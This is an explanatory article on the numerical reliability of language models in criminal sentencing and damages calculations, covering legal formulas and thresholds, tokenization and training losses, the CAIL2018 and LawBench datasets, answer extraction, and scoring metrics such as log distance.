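# Numerical reliability of language models in sentencing and damages calculations

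## The numbers courts decide and how a language model produces one

Criminal courts set prison terms and fines, and civil courts and tribunals set the sums that one party owes another. Since at least 2023, researchers have given court cases to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and compared the models' figures with the courts'. A model's numerical reliability is how closely its figure matches the one the law requires or, where the law leaves room for discretion, the one a court chose. How much a mismatch matters depends on the kind of number, because the law settles some figures completely and others hardly at all.

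### Three kinds of legal number

Some amounts follow from a formula, so only one answer is correct. In Great Britain, an employee made redundant after at least two years' service has a right to a minimum payment. According to *Redundancy pay*, a guide by the workplace advisory service Acas, the employer owes half a week's pay for each full year worked up to the age of 21, one week's pay for each full year from 22 to 40, and one and a half weeks' pay for each full year from 41. Service beyond 20 years does not count, and neither does weekly pay above a cap. For a 36-year-old with seven years' service who earns £579 a week, the government's online calculator, *Calculate your statutory redundancy pay* (2025), gives £4,053, which is seven times £579.

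The arithmetic is easy, but a person can still get the inputs wrong. Someone who leaves after eight years and eleven months with pay in place of notice must add the eight weeks of statutory notice to their length of service, as Acas explains, and so receives redundancy pay for nine years of service. The weekly cap also changes. It was £719 for a redundancy in April 2025 and is now £751, according to the Acas guide. Chinese severance pay is calculated similarly, generally at one month's salary for each year of service, according to Chambers' *Employment 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers. Income tax on a known income is the same kind of number.

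The law sets a sentencing range, the minimum and maximum penalty for an offence of a given gravity, and the judge chooses a prison term within it. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of a man named Deng, who in 2021 cheated a victim in Hunan province out of RMB 50,000 by pretending to own some timber. Chinese criminal law punishes fraud of a "large" amount with up to three years in prison and fraud of a "huge" amount with three to ten years. Other documents set the threshold between the two, and under the Hunan High Court's implementing rules RMB 50,000 is huge. The crime amount (the total sum stolen, defrauded or taken in bribes) therefore put Deng in the range of three to ten years. He had confessed, repaid the victim and been forgiven, and the court gave him three years.

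Judges in England and Wales work with a finer grid. Theft carries a maximum of seven years in prison, but the Sentencing Council's *Theft from the person*, a guideline that covers most kinds of theft, divides the offence by harm and culpability. For a theft of goods worth £15,000, with some planning and no significant further harm, the guideline gives a starting point of one year in custody and a range of 26 weeks to two years. The judge moves up or down from the starting point for factors such as previous convictions, then reduces the sentence for any guilty plea. To set a fine under the same guideline, the court chooses a percentage and multiplies it by the offender's relevant weekly income. A "Band B" fine starts at 100% and can range from 75% to 125%.

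Damages for suffering have the least structure. These non-pecuniary damages compensate for harm that has no market price. Under a practice direction in the European Court of Human Rights' *Rules of Court* (2025), such harm "does not lend itself to precise calculation", and applicants need not name a sum. The judges consider the violation's gravity, duration and effects, along with their own awards in similar cases. They also adjust for economic conditions in the country that has to pay, so similar injuries can bring different amounts in different states. Outsiders have to infer what drives the awards from the awards themselves, as Fikfak did with 13 years of the Court's case law in *Non-Pecuniary Damages before the European Court of Human Rights*.

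Some legal systems limit this discretion. In Britain, the Employment Tribunals' *Eighth Addendum to Presidential Guidance Originally Issued on 5 September 2017* (2026) sets three bands of awards for injury to feelings in claims from 6 April 2026. The bands are £1,300 to £12,600 for less serious cases, £12,600 to £37,700 for the middle band, and £37,700 to £62,900 for the most serious cases, with higher awards possible in exceptional circumstances. The middle band alone is about £25,000 wide, and tribunals have no formula for choosing an amount within it.

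A single case can call for more than one kind of number. The human rights court calculates an applicant's lost earnings as exactly as the evidence permits, and in the same ruling it may also award a sum for distress. In Deng's case, the court had to look up a threshold before it had any choice to make, and if he had cheated five people, it would also have had to calculate a total. A model can fail at the exact part, the judgment, or both, and the final figure alone often doesn't show which.

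### How a language model writes a figure

A language model is trained to predict text one token at a time. A token can be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a group of digits. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This loop produces an answer such as "18 months" in the same way as any other phrase.

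Model families split numbers into tokens differently. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) give the example of 578, which is one token in Llama 3, a 2024 model from Meta, and three tokens (5, 7 and 8) in Qwen 2, Mistral and Gemma 2, models of the same generation. Vocabularies built purely from the frequency of character strings can split numbers even less regularly. According to *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), 12345 may be a single token if it is common enough in the training text, while 12346 is split into 123 and 46.

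One model writes the 18 of "18 months" in a single step, and another writes a 1 and then an 8. After the 1, the second model could still end up at 1 month, 12 months or 180. Neither model measures a length of time and then reports it. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, point out that a model stores each token as a learned list of values, and that it learns the list for 153 without being told how large 153 is. Whatever the model has learned about 153 being next to 154 comes indirectly, from the contexts in which the two numbers appear in text. A court would also treat "18 months", "eighteen months" and "one year and six months" as the same penalty, but the model assigns a separate probability to each of the three strings.

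Baeumel and colleagues tested whether very small models work out a whole number before they start writing it. They trained four-layer networks only on three-digit addition, with the digits written in reverse, units first. They then tried to read the digits of the answer from each network's internal state just before it began writing. In networks that wrote one digit at a time, they could recover the first digit but were near chance on the other two. In networks that wrote the whole number as one token, they could recover all three. A large commercial model may not behave the same way with a prison term, because these are toy systems and adding in reverse order lets a network leave the later digits until it needs them. Still, the experiment shows that a system can write a correct three-digit number without having worked out all of it before it starts.

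There are several ways to get a better figure out of a model, and Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Law*, list them among the main mechanisms of legal systems built on language models. Four of them come up again and again in tests of sentencing and damages:

- Prompting is the writing of the instructions and case facts that the model receives, and it leaves the model itself unchanged.
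- In step-by-step reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps, such as the crime amount and the sentencing range, before it writes the final figure.
- Retrieval is a search through a collection of documents for passages that bear on the case, which the system then adds to the text in front of the model.
- Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on examples of one task, for instance case facts paired with the sentences that courts imposed, and so changes the model's internal values.

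Chen and colleagues tried all four on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model from 2025. Their retrieval system could search 51,784 statutes as well as legal books, earlier cases and sentencing guidelines, and by default returned the three best matches for each query. The guidelines matter in a case like Deng's because the model could not have learned from the statute alone that RMB 50,000 is a huge amount.

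### Legal judgment prediction and CAIL2018

Most of the prison-term tests come from research on legal judgment prediction, the task of predicting a court's outcome from the facts of a case. Fred Kort published a mathematical analysis of right-to-counsel cases in the US Supreme Court in 1957, and for decades afterwards researchers worked with small collections of cases and hand-picked variables. Researchers now usually try to predict the statute that applies (in Chinese law, the article of the criminal code), the charge, and the penalty. The three are linked because the charge must fit the article and the prison term must fall within the article's limits.

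Progress on all three needed a large stock of judgments in a uniform format, which China had. For *CAIL2018*, Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) started with 5,730,302 criminal documents from China Judgments Online, the public database of the Supreme People's Court. They kept only judgments with a single defendant and dropped charges and articles that appeared fewer than 30 times. That left 2,676,075 cases covering 183 articles and 202 charges. They used the facts section of each judgment as the input, and extracted the article, charge and prison term from the court's decision with pattern-matching rules. In the example they print, a defendant named Hu received 12 months for intentional injury under article 234.

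The dataset is named after the 2018 Chinese AI and Law challenge, a competition that drew 601 teams. Contestants had to give the prison term as a whole number of months, and the organisers scored it by its distance from the term the court had imposed. Zhong, Xiao and colleagues report in *Overview of CAIL2018* (2018) that the prison term was the hardest of the three targets. A judge's figure depends on many details, such as the defendant's age and the amount of money involved, and a program has to find them in the text of the fact section. Teams that extracted such details with hand-written rules greatly improved their prison-term results.

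As a baseline, the dataset's creators, Xiao and colleagues, trained a convolutional neural network, a common text classifier of the time. It got the charge right in 97.6% of test cases and the prison term in 78.2%. The second figure overstates how well it predicted prison terms, because some terms are far more common than others. For each term, the classifier identified on average only 36.1% of the cases that had it, with rare terms counting as much as common ones. Most of the 2018 systems chose among preset classes of prison term instead of writing a number, because contestants had found that simple linear regression, which estimates the number of months directly, did worse.

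Researchers continued to use CAIL2018 when language models arrived. Fei, Shen and colleagues (2023) drew on it for four of the 20 tasks in LawBench, a test of Chinese legal skills that they ran on 51 models. In two of the four tasks, the model must give a prison term, with the relevant article of law supplied in one and not in the other. Chen and colleagues sampled 82,138 cases from CAIL2018 for their experiments. Other collections include CAIL-Long, which *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022) describes as holding about 1.1 million criminal and 1.1 million civil cases.

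CAIL2018 leaves out every case with more than one defendant, so it does not test how a model divides blame among co-defendants. Chen and colleagues also removed death sentences, life sentences, cases without a prison term, and cases with several charges or several applicable articles. The remaining cases are the simpler part of a criminal court's work, and a good score on them does not show how well a model would handle the rest.

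### The court's own figure as the reference

To score a model's number, researchers need a reference figure to compare it with. Most studies use the figure the real court imposed or awarded. This figure is useful because a judge with legal authority chose it, it had consequences for a real person, and software can find it in the published judgment. Asking lawyers to work out a fresh answer for each of 2.7 million cases would be infeasible.

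Another weakness comes from how the datasets are built. The fact section of a judgment is the court's own account, written by people who knew the outcome. The model therefore doesn't have to weigh conflicting evidence, which makes its task easier than the judge's. But if the court mentioned a guilty plea or a repayment only in its reasoning, a dataset that keeps only the fact section omits it, and the model has to match the court's figure without one of the reasons for it.

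When a formula fixes the amount, the reference figure is the right answer, and applying the formula would reveal any multiplication error by the tribunal. A prison term or an award for suffering is one of several defensible answers. For Deng's fraud, the court applied the legal range of three to ten years and chose 36 months. Model answers of 42 and 30 months would both miss that reference by six months, but only the 30-month answer would fall below the legal minimum. A score based only on distance would therefore rate them equally. Awards for injury to feelings leave even more room, since £15,000 and £35,000 both lie in the middle band.

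Judges differ from one another, so a gap between a model's prison term and a court's in a single case proves little. Over thousands of cases, the differences between judges should largely cancel out. If the model's terms are still longer than the courts' on average, the cause is more likely to be the model or something the dataset left out.

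## Why language models get legal figures wrong

The strongest models of 2026 rarely get the arithmetic in a sentencing or damages case wrong, since most of it is addition, subtraction and percentages. Small and older models still make mistakes. In *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several of these models on short arithmetic problems that mix the four basic operations. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) then got 70% of new problems exactly right, and a version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters got 43%.

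A strong model is more likely to go wrong in choosing which amounts to add, which rule to apply, or how large a figure to treat as normal than in the arithmetic itself. Researchers have tested some of these causes of error by experiment but have only argued for others. *Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) observes that general-purpose models can calculate but often leave out steps that the law requires. *LawBench* (2023) classes calculating criminal damages as numerical reasoning and choosing a prison term as legal judgment prediction.

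### A training loss that ignores distance

During training, a program compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that actually came next. The program computes a penalty, called the loss, and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. The usual loss is cross-entropy. For a number made of K tokens, the formula that Song and Bahri (2025), in *Decoding-based Regression*, set out comes down to this:

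loss = −log p(token 1) − log p(token 2 | token 1) − … − log p(token K | all earlier tokens)

Here p(token 2 | token 1) is the probability the model assigns to the correct second token after the correct first token. The formula uses only the probabilities of correct tokens, so the result doesn't depend on how the model spreads the remaining probability over wrong tokens.

Suppose a court awarded €10,000 and the model writes one digit per token. One version of the model gives 100% probability to every correct digit except the second, where it gives 90% to the correct 0 and 10% to a 5, which would lead to €15,000. Another version splits its probability only on the first digit, with 90% on the correct 1 and 10% on a 5, which would lead to €510,000. The cross-entropy loss is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, for both versions, although the possible error is €5,000 in the first and €500,000 in the second.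 A loss based on the expected error in euros would be 10% of those amounts, or €500 and €50,000.

Cross-entropy loss does not account for how far a wrong digit is from the correct one. Zausinger, Pennig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regress, Don't Guess* that if the correct digit is 4, the loss penalizes a wrong 9 no more than a wrong 5. *Numeracy for Language Models* (2018) described cross-entropy as the typical training target for neural language models, and according to *DEL* (2026) it remains dominant in the GPT, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families.

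Later stages of training can have the same gap. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further with reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's answers and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The score for the final sentence was 1 if the prison term fell into the right one of ten intervals and 0 otherwise, so a term one interval too long scored the same as a term ten years too long.

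The formula ignores the distance between numbers, but it is much less certain how many wrong figures result from this. Zausinger and colleagues trained a 220-million-parameter version of T5, an older Google model, with an added penalty that grows with numerical distance. Its share of exactly correct answers to familiar kinds of maths question rose from 64% to 75%. Zuo and colleagues tested the effect of distance more directly on two small Qwen2.5 models. They added their own distance-based penalty, then scrambled the distances, so that a 3 might count as closer to an 8 than to a 4. On school maths problems, the scores were 55.0% with ordinary training, 56.2% with scrambled distances and 57.2% with true ones. On reading clock faces, they were 46.4%, 68.0% and 68.6%. True distances did best on all five test sets, but never beat scrambled ones by more than a percentage point, so most of the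 gain on clock faces had little to do with closeness in value.

Song and Bahri of Google DeepMind also have evidence that ordinary training can be enough. They trained small networks to write numbers token by token with plain cross-entropy, and found them about as accurate as standard regression models, which output a quantity directly and learn from its distance to the right answer. If the training data contain many similar cases that ended in 10, 12 and 14 months, a model minimizes its loss by matching its probabilities to that spread, and in doing so it in effect learns that 12 lies between 10 and 14. But greater precision takes more data. In their analysis of numbers written in binary, each extra digit doubles one component of the error unless the number of examples also doubles.

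### What models store about the size of a number

The flaw in the loss would matter less if a trained model held accurate information about magnitude anyway, and work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that many do. Researchers usually look for this information with a probe, a simple program fitted to read one quantity from a model's internal state. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that a probe on Mistral-7B explained more than 99.8% of the variation in the logarithms of numbers in simple test prompts. For numbers in scientific papers, which include dates, labels and measurements, it explained 51%. Judgments also contain different kinds of numbers, such as dates, article numbers and case numbers, so the second result is probably the better guide to legal text.

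Researchers disagree about how models store numbers. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) finds that six models from three families represent numbers in ordinary sentences as a combination of wave-like patterns. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that probes could identify a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost without error in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit, so these models keep fine detail as well as rough size. Earlier studies had found stored numbers imprecise, which *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) attributes to the probes those studies used.

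*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports evidence that language models represent numbers by their rough size. The logarithm of a number explained 55–63% of the variation in how far apart models place numbers internally, while the count of digits explained 8–15%. On a logarithmic scale, €10,000 is as far from €20,000 as €100,000 is from €200,000. This sense of size would suit an award for distress, where the judge wants the right order of magnitude. It would be poor for checking a legal threshold of 30,000, because 29,800 and 30,200 differ by only about 1.3%, and a model would need the exact digits to tell which side of the threshold a figure falls on. This is an inference from how models space numbers internally, and the probing studies did not use legal cases.

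### Finding the amounts that count

The facts of a theft or fraud case seldom state the crime amount in one place. They mention what the defendant took on each occasion, along with sums that don't belong in the total, such as the price of a repair or money the victim kept. Before language models took over this work, *Exploiting Contrastive Learning and Numerical Evidence for Confusing Legal Judgment Prediction* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2022) argued that it would be easier for a program to identify which numbers count and then add them than to produce the total directly.

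They had a set of Chinese cases with known totals, but nobody had marked which numbers made up each total. So they wrote an algorithm that searched each case for sentences whose amounts added up to the total, and treated those amounts as the relevant ones. They trained a recogniser on the 3,275 cases labelled this way, summed the amounts it picked out, and passed the sum to an existing program that predicted the class of prison term.

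In one example, a defendant stole two electric tricycles, priced at 5,600 and 4,800, and was caught trying to steal a battery. Without the total value of the stolen goods, the predictor gave a sentence of under six months. With the extracted total of 10,400, it gave nine to twelve months, which matched the court's sentence.

Gan and colleagues added their method to four predictors and measured F1, a score out of 100 that combines how often a predicted class is right with how many true cases of that class the program finds. On charges where the amount matters most, the original scores ran from 26.8 to 28.6, and the full method raised them by 1.0 to 3.7 points. The extracted amount added 0.9 to 2.0 points, and a separate technique for telling similar cases apart also contributed to the rise. This is experimental evidence that scattered amounts caused some of the errors, but only a small share,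 since no predictor scored above 31 even with the total supplied.

The method's algorithm could also only add, so it could not deduct the value of property the defendant had already returned, which should come off the crime amount. A current language model can list the amounts in its written reasoning, subtract what was returned and add up the rest without a separate recogniser, but it must still identify which amounts to include.

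### How one missing theft changes the range

Article 264 of China's Criminal Law punishes theft of a "large" amount with up to three years in prison and theft of a "huge" amount with three to ten years, the same two ranges as the fraud law in Deng's case. Theft of an "especially huge" amount carries a higher range. A 2013 interpretation by China's highest court and highest prosecuting office let each province set the minimum for a "huge" amount between 30,000 and 100,000 yuan.

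In a province where the threshold for a "huge" amount is 30,000 yuan, a defendant steals goods worth 12,000, 9,500 and 8,700 yuan on three occasions. The total is 30,200 yuan, so the amount is "huge" and the sentencing range is three to ten years. If a model overlooks the last theft, it adds the other two correctly, gets 21,500 yuan, and places the case in the range of up to three years. It then adjusts for the confession, the repayment and the defendant's record within the wrong range.

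How much an error matters depends far more on how close the true total is to the threshold than on the size of the error. In this case, any omission of more than 200 yuan would have the same effect as leaving out the third theft. Had the first theft been worth 32,000 yuan instead of 12,000, the true total would be 50,200. Leaving out the last item would reduce it to 41,500, which still counts as "huge", so the sentencing range would not change.

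All of this follows from the law and simple addition, so it needs no experiment. But it does not show how often models' errors move real cases across a legal threshold, and neither would an average error in yuan.

### Ranges and local lines the model may lack

A model that gets the total right must still compare it with the right threshold. If the province in the example had set its threshold at 50,000 yuan, a total of 30,200 would fall into the lower range after all. The threshold is usually set outside the statute, as in Deng's case, and a model may have seen it rarely or never in training.

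The results of Chen and colleagues fit this explanation but don't prove it. On CJO22, a set of 1,698 Chinese cases, Qwen3-8B placed 22.7% of prison terms in the correct one of ten intervals when it reasoned step by step without retrieval. With documents from a search system, it reached 29.0%. The system covered guidelines but also returned earlier cases, and a similar case with a known sentence could help even a model that had already memorised the thresholds. Model size made a bigger difference. Without retrieval or written reasoning, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 15.1% and the 235-billion-parameter version scored 37.3%. The larger model may have memorised more law, or it may interpret the facts of a case better. A direct test would ask each model for the local threshold, then check whether its sentencing errors occur in the cases where it got the threshold wrong.

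Bi, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Judicial knowledge-enhanced magnitude-aware reasoning for numerical legal judgment prediction*, built sentencing thresholds into a system called NumLJP. They wanted it to recognise both the order of numbers and the distances between them, for example that 400 is less than 500 and that 500 is closer to 400 than to 800. In training, NumLJP filled in numbers that the researchers had blanked out of sentencing guidelines, which helped it memorise them. To predict the outcome of a case, it selected the guideline that fitted, put the numbers from the guideline and the case on a common scale, and compared them.

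Bi and colleagues tested NumLJP on three sets of real cases. Its macro-F1 score, which weights rare and common outcomes equally, was higher than those of the competing systems by at least 9.53% for penalties and 11.57% for imprisonment. The design combined better knowledge of the thresholds with better comparison of magnitudes, so the overall gain doesn't show how much each contributed. The competing systems were legal prediction programs that predate chatbots.

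### Errors carried over from earlier steps

A legal figure usually depends on a chain of decisions, so an early mistake can make it wrong even if every later step is correct. *Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* gives traffic accident cases as one example, in which the court determines liability, then insurance cover, then several layers of compensation. Leaving insurance aside, suppose a victim lost 200,000 yuan and a court would hold the driver 70% liable. The award would be 140,000 yuan. A model that set liability at 50% would get 100,000 yuan, even though it multiplied correctly.

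A wrong charge has a similar effect in criminal cases, because the charge determines which sentencing range applies. In another of Gan and colleagues' examples, a man gathered three others and slashed an acquaintance with a knife after a quarrel at a market. The original predictor wrongly predicted intentional injury instead of the Chinese offence of picking quarrels, and it also got the class of prison term wrong. After the researchers changed the predictor, it got both right.

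In *Tasks over Application Manuals*, Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) studied a longer chain of steps with GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of August 2025. US federal courts look up a range of months in prison in a table, using a number called the offence level. To find this level, a lawyer starts from the statute, looks up the guideline for that offence, and adjusts the level for details of the crime. With several counts, the lawyer repeats this for each one and then combines the results. For example, two counts at levels 30 and 29 might combine to 32 before any reductions. An error in either starting level can carry into the combined level, so that later reductions start from the wrong number.

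In one study, researchers gave GPT-5 the facts of 200 federal cases and access to the statutes and sentencing manuals, using four set-ups. The model did best when it used search tools to browse the manuals, but it still found the exact offence level in only 15.5% of cases. The average error ranged from 2.3 to 3.0 levels across the four set-ups. A shift of three levels can add tens of months to the sentencing range, and well over five years in the most serious cases. Lack of access to the rules can't explain these errors, though part of the difficulty is finding the right rule in a manual of about 600 pages.

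Soni and colleagues read 25 of the failed attempts and labelled the first visible mistake in each. In 16, the model first went wrong by choosing the guideline poorly or combining the counts inconsistently. Five missed a required element, such as a mandatory reduction, and four stopped before the calculation was complete. The researchers did not correct these mistakes and let the model continue, so they did not directly test whether the mistakes caused the wrong totals.

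Their reference figures each came from a sentencing memorandum, preferably the prosecution's, rather than from the judge. Reviewers confirmed that the case documents supported the proposed level, but a defence lawyer could sometimes have argued for a different one, so a few of GPT-5's "errors" may be defensible.

### Many small outcomes and a few extreme ones

Awards and sentences are spread unevenly around their average. Suppose a tribunal decides ten similar claims and awards nothing in three of them, €3,000 in two, and €5,000, €8,000, €10,000, €20,000 and €300,000 in the other five. The most common award is zero, the median is €4,000 and the mean is €34,900, although nine of the ten claimants received €20,000 or less.

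The best guess among these numbers depends on how errors are penalised. Song and Bahri note that the mean is best for squared error, the median for absolute error, and the most common value if only an exact match counts. A language model that always writes its most likely tokens tends towards the most common value. Even the median misses the ten awards by €33,700 on average, and the €300,000 award accounts for nearly nine-tenths of that. To do better, a model has to identify the exceptional claim from the facts, and it has few exceptional cases to learn from.

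Awards by the European Court of Human Rights are skewed, and in *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026) found that every type of model they tried struggled with the zeros and the high awards. The skew may not be the only reason, because the researchers did not give the models what the applicants had claimed or how the Court justified its award. The 2018 baseline on CAIL2018 similarly did far worse on rare prison terms than on common ones.

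## Extracting the figure from an answer and scoring it

A language model answers in words, so scoring its figure starts with extraction, which means finding the figure in the answer and converting it to a standard unit such as months. A formula then compares the result with the reference figure. The same answer can score high or low depending on how a study handles these two steps.

### LawBench's rules for prison terms

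LawBench instructs the model to give only the length of the sentence, in months, between a label and an end marker. Answers don't always follow this format, so Fei and colleagues search the whole answer with a program. It converts Chinese numerals to digits, picks out digits directly before a word such as "month" or "year", and multiplies years by 12.

An answer may contain several such figures. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) state in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* that the program uses the first figure in months, or the first figure in years if the answer has none in months. The table shows these rules applied by hand to some answers a model might give, translated from Chinese.

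| Answer | Months extracted | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Eighteen months | 18 | Nothing |
| Three years and six months | 6 | The answer means 42 |
| Three years to five years | 36 | Only the lower end counts |
| Three to five years | 60 | Only the upper end counts |
| Ten months, suspended for one year | 10 | The suspension disappears |
| One year, suspended for one year and six months | 6 | The figure comes from the suspension period |
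| Death, suspended for two years | 24 | A death sentence becomes a short prison term |
| Life imprisonment | None | The answer counts as missing |

If the court imposed 42 months, a model that writes "three years and six months" is right, but the program records 6. The two versions of the range differ only in whether the model repeats the word "years". Taking the midpoint, 48 months, or treating any range as a missing answer would at least give both versions the same result. Dates can also cause errors, because Chinese uses the same character for a calendar year and for a length in years. If an answer mentions the year 2014 first and has no figure in months, the program extracts 24,168 months.

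Such errors should be rare when a model follows the instruction to answer in months. They become more likely when it first reasons step by step in writing, as in one of the prompts that Jiang and Yang (2024) tried on LawBench's cases in *Agents on the Bench*. The model may mention the legal minimum or time already spent in detention before it gives its own figure, and a program that takes the first match would score the wrong number.

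Even a correctly extracted figure does not show whether a sentence is suspended. Ten months in prison and ten months suspended both give the number 10, but a defendant with a suspended sentence normally does not go to prison. A study would need to record suspension in a second field and score it separately.

### Pattern matching and language models as extractors

Researchers face the same problem when they extract reference figures from judgments, and a mistake there means every model is scored against a wrong answer. *Automated Extraction of Sentencing Decisions from Court Cases in the Hebrew Language* (2021) compared hand-written rules with trained classifiers. The classifiers were accurate at finding the right sentence of text, but the rules were better at extracting the actual prison time. All the systems tended to confuse probation with actual imprisonment, which judges often state together.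 The error analysis also includes fines that carry a jail term as the alternative, such as 30 days instead of 5,000 shekels. Legal experts who rated the sentences of text picked by the rules did not fully agree, which suggests that a single sentence, read without the rest of the document, may not show whether someone actually went to prison.

Those classifiers predate current language models, which have compared more favorably with patterns. *What Are the Facts?* (2025) tested methods for finding the passage of a verdict that describes the crime. Simple patterns found a passage in 40.5% of verdicts, elaborate patterns in 97% and a language model in 98.75%. The best method, at 99.5%, ran the elaborate patterns first and used the model only where they failed. *The impact of fine tuning in LLaMA on hallucinations* (2025) reports that language models had a larger advantage over patterns in extracting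 details from judgments about accidents. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, reached 86.1% accuracy, and a fine-tuned Llama model reached 79.4%.

The two results probably differ because one set of text is more uniform than the other. Courts use standard phrases for some parts of a judgment, and patterns can extract those with little computation. *Adaptive Sentencing Prediction with Guaranteed Accuracy and Legal Interpretability* (2025) uses patterns for case numbers and dates, and a language model for details such as the severity of harm. Legal experts checked the output and found that more than 98% of the extracted details in the latest sample were correct.

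Chatbot answers are less uniform than court orders, which is a reason to use a language model to extract the figures. In *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), the model under test writes the reasoning and ruling for a real Chinese case, and a second model, Qwen3-Plus, extracts items such as the charge, prison term and fine. Fixed formulas, rather than Qwen3-Plus, then score the figures.

The researchers report an average extraction accuracy of 99.41% for Qwen3-Plus. If that rate held for prison terms, Qwen3-Plus would extract the wrong term in about six of the benchmark's 1,022 criminal cases, too few to affect a model's average much. But an average over many kinds of item can hide a higher error rate on an unusual kind. The awkward answers in the table above would make a good test for any extractor, whether it uses patterns or a language model.

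### Any matching number counts as the crime amount

LawBench also asks for the crime amount in a case, and tells the model to give the total without the calculation. Models often showed the calculation anyway, so Fei and colleagues extract every number in the answer and count the answer as correct if any of them equals the true total. But in multiple-choice tasks with one right answer, they mark any answer that contains several options as wrong.

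Suppose a defendant stole goods worth 12,000 and 9,500 yuan, and the facts also mention 8,700 yuan that somebody else stole. The true crime amount is 21,500 yuan. A model writes that the first two thefts come to 21,500, then adds the third and gives a total of 30,200. LawBench would score this answer as correct because 21,500 appears in it. Where the threshold for a "huge" amount is 30,000 yuan, the model's total would put the defendant in the wrong sentencing range.

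A model can also be scored correct for copying the question. In the example printed in *LawBench*, a man stole 26 chickens, and the facts already give their total value as RMB 2,094, so a model that repeated the facts would produce the right number. Ziya-LLaMA-13B, a model from 2023, tended to paraphrase the question, although its accuracy of 12.8% suggests that this seldom helped.

The rule makes no difference to an answer with a single number. It can raise the scores of models that write out long calculations, but the scores alone don't show by how much. Fei and colleagues released the models' answers, so anyone could regrade them using only the last number in each. That rule would also fail sometimes, for instance when a model gives the total and then adds that the defendant has returned 3,000 yuan. Stanford AIMS Lab has regraded the crime-amount answers, but it used LawBench's own code,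 so its grading should be just as lenient.

### Exact match and average error

Once a study has a predicted figure p and a reference figure t for each of N cases, the simplest score is exact match:

exact match = number of cases where p = t, divided by N

Exact match suits an amount that follows from a formula, such as the redundancy payment of £4,053, and LawBench uses it for crime amounts. For prison terms, *JPO* (2026) calls it "often too strict", since the length of a sentence is a continuous quantity that depends on the details of each case. If the court imposed 36 months, answers of 35 months and 350 months would both score zero.

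Mean absolute error keeps the size of each miss. Its formula is:

mean absolute error = (|p₁ − t₁| + |p₂ − t₂| + … + |p_N − t_N|) / N

The mean absolute error is in months or money, which makes it easy to interpret, but a few extreme cases can dominate it. The median absolute error is the middle value when the errors are sorted by size. In the earlier example of ten awards, always answering €4,000 gave a mean absolute error of €33,700, mostly because of the €300,000 award. The median absolute error is only €4,000, and it would stay the same if the error on that award were ten times as large.

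Neither measure shows whether a model tends to be too harsh or too lenient. A study has to average the signed difference p − t to find that out.

### Scores based on ratios

Twelve extra months matter more, relative to the sentence, when the court imposed one year than when it imposed ten. Normalized value similarity takes this into account:

similarity = 1 − |p − t| / max(p, t)

ChJGBench scores fines, civil payments and prison terms by comparing the model's figure with the court's. When both are positive, the score equals the smaller figure divided by the larger one. A prison term double the court's and one half as long as the court's both score 0.50, although the first is off by twice as many months.

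The CAIL2018 competition compared logarithms instead. Zhong and colleagues defined the distance between two prison terms as

d = |ln(p + 1) − ln(t + 1)|

where adding 1 keeps the logarithm defined for a term of zero months. A prediction earned 1.0 if d was at most 0.2, then 0.8 up to 0.4, 0.6 up to 0.6, 0.4 up to 0.8, 0.2 up to 1.0, and nothing beyond that. With natural logarithms, any answer from 10 to 14 months earns full marks when the court imposed 12. When it imposed 120, the full-mark range runs from 99 to 146 months, which is almost four years wide. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* also gives a version without the steps, which simply averages d over all cases.

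### LawBench's log distance

LawBench scores prison terms by "normalized log distance", which Fei and colleagues describe as the logarithm of the difference between the extracted and the correct answer, normalized to lie between 0 and 1. Taken literally, this means subtracting before taking the logarithm, and Jiang and Yang write the formula that way. But then every 12-month error would get the same score, however long the correct prison term.

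LawBench's metric in fact takes the logarithms first. According to Hu, Xiao and colleagues, the official metric uses the same distance d as CAIL2018 and divides it by the logarithm of 216, which as a prison term would be 18 years. As a score out of 100, where higher is better, this gives:

score = 100 × (1 − |ln(p + 1) − ln(t + 1)| / ln 216)

*LawBench* is consistent with this. It states that its tasks use the official metrics of their data sources, except for one task the researchers defined themselves, and its prison terms come from CAIL2018. If Jiang and Yang calculated their scores by the formula they wrote, their scores can't be compared with LawBench's, even though both come from the same cases.

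GPT-4 scored about 82 on LawBench's prison-term tasks in 2023. That score corresponds to an average log distance of 0.18 × ln 216, or about 0.97, between the model's figure and the court's. After one month is added to each, the two figures differ by a factor of about 2.6. If the court imposed 12 months, an error of this size means an answer of about 33 months or about 4. If it imposed 120 months, it means an answer of about 317 months or about 45. A score of 82 therefore doesn't mean that 82% of answers were right or that the average error was 18%.

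Because the score is an average, very different patterns of error can produce the same score. A model could score 82 by being exactly right in half the cases and wrong by a factor of nearly 7 in the other half.

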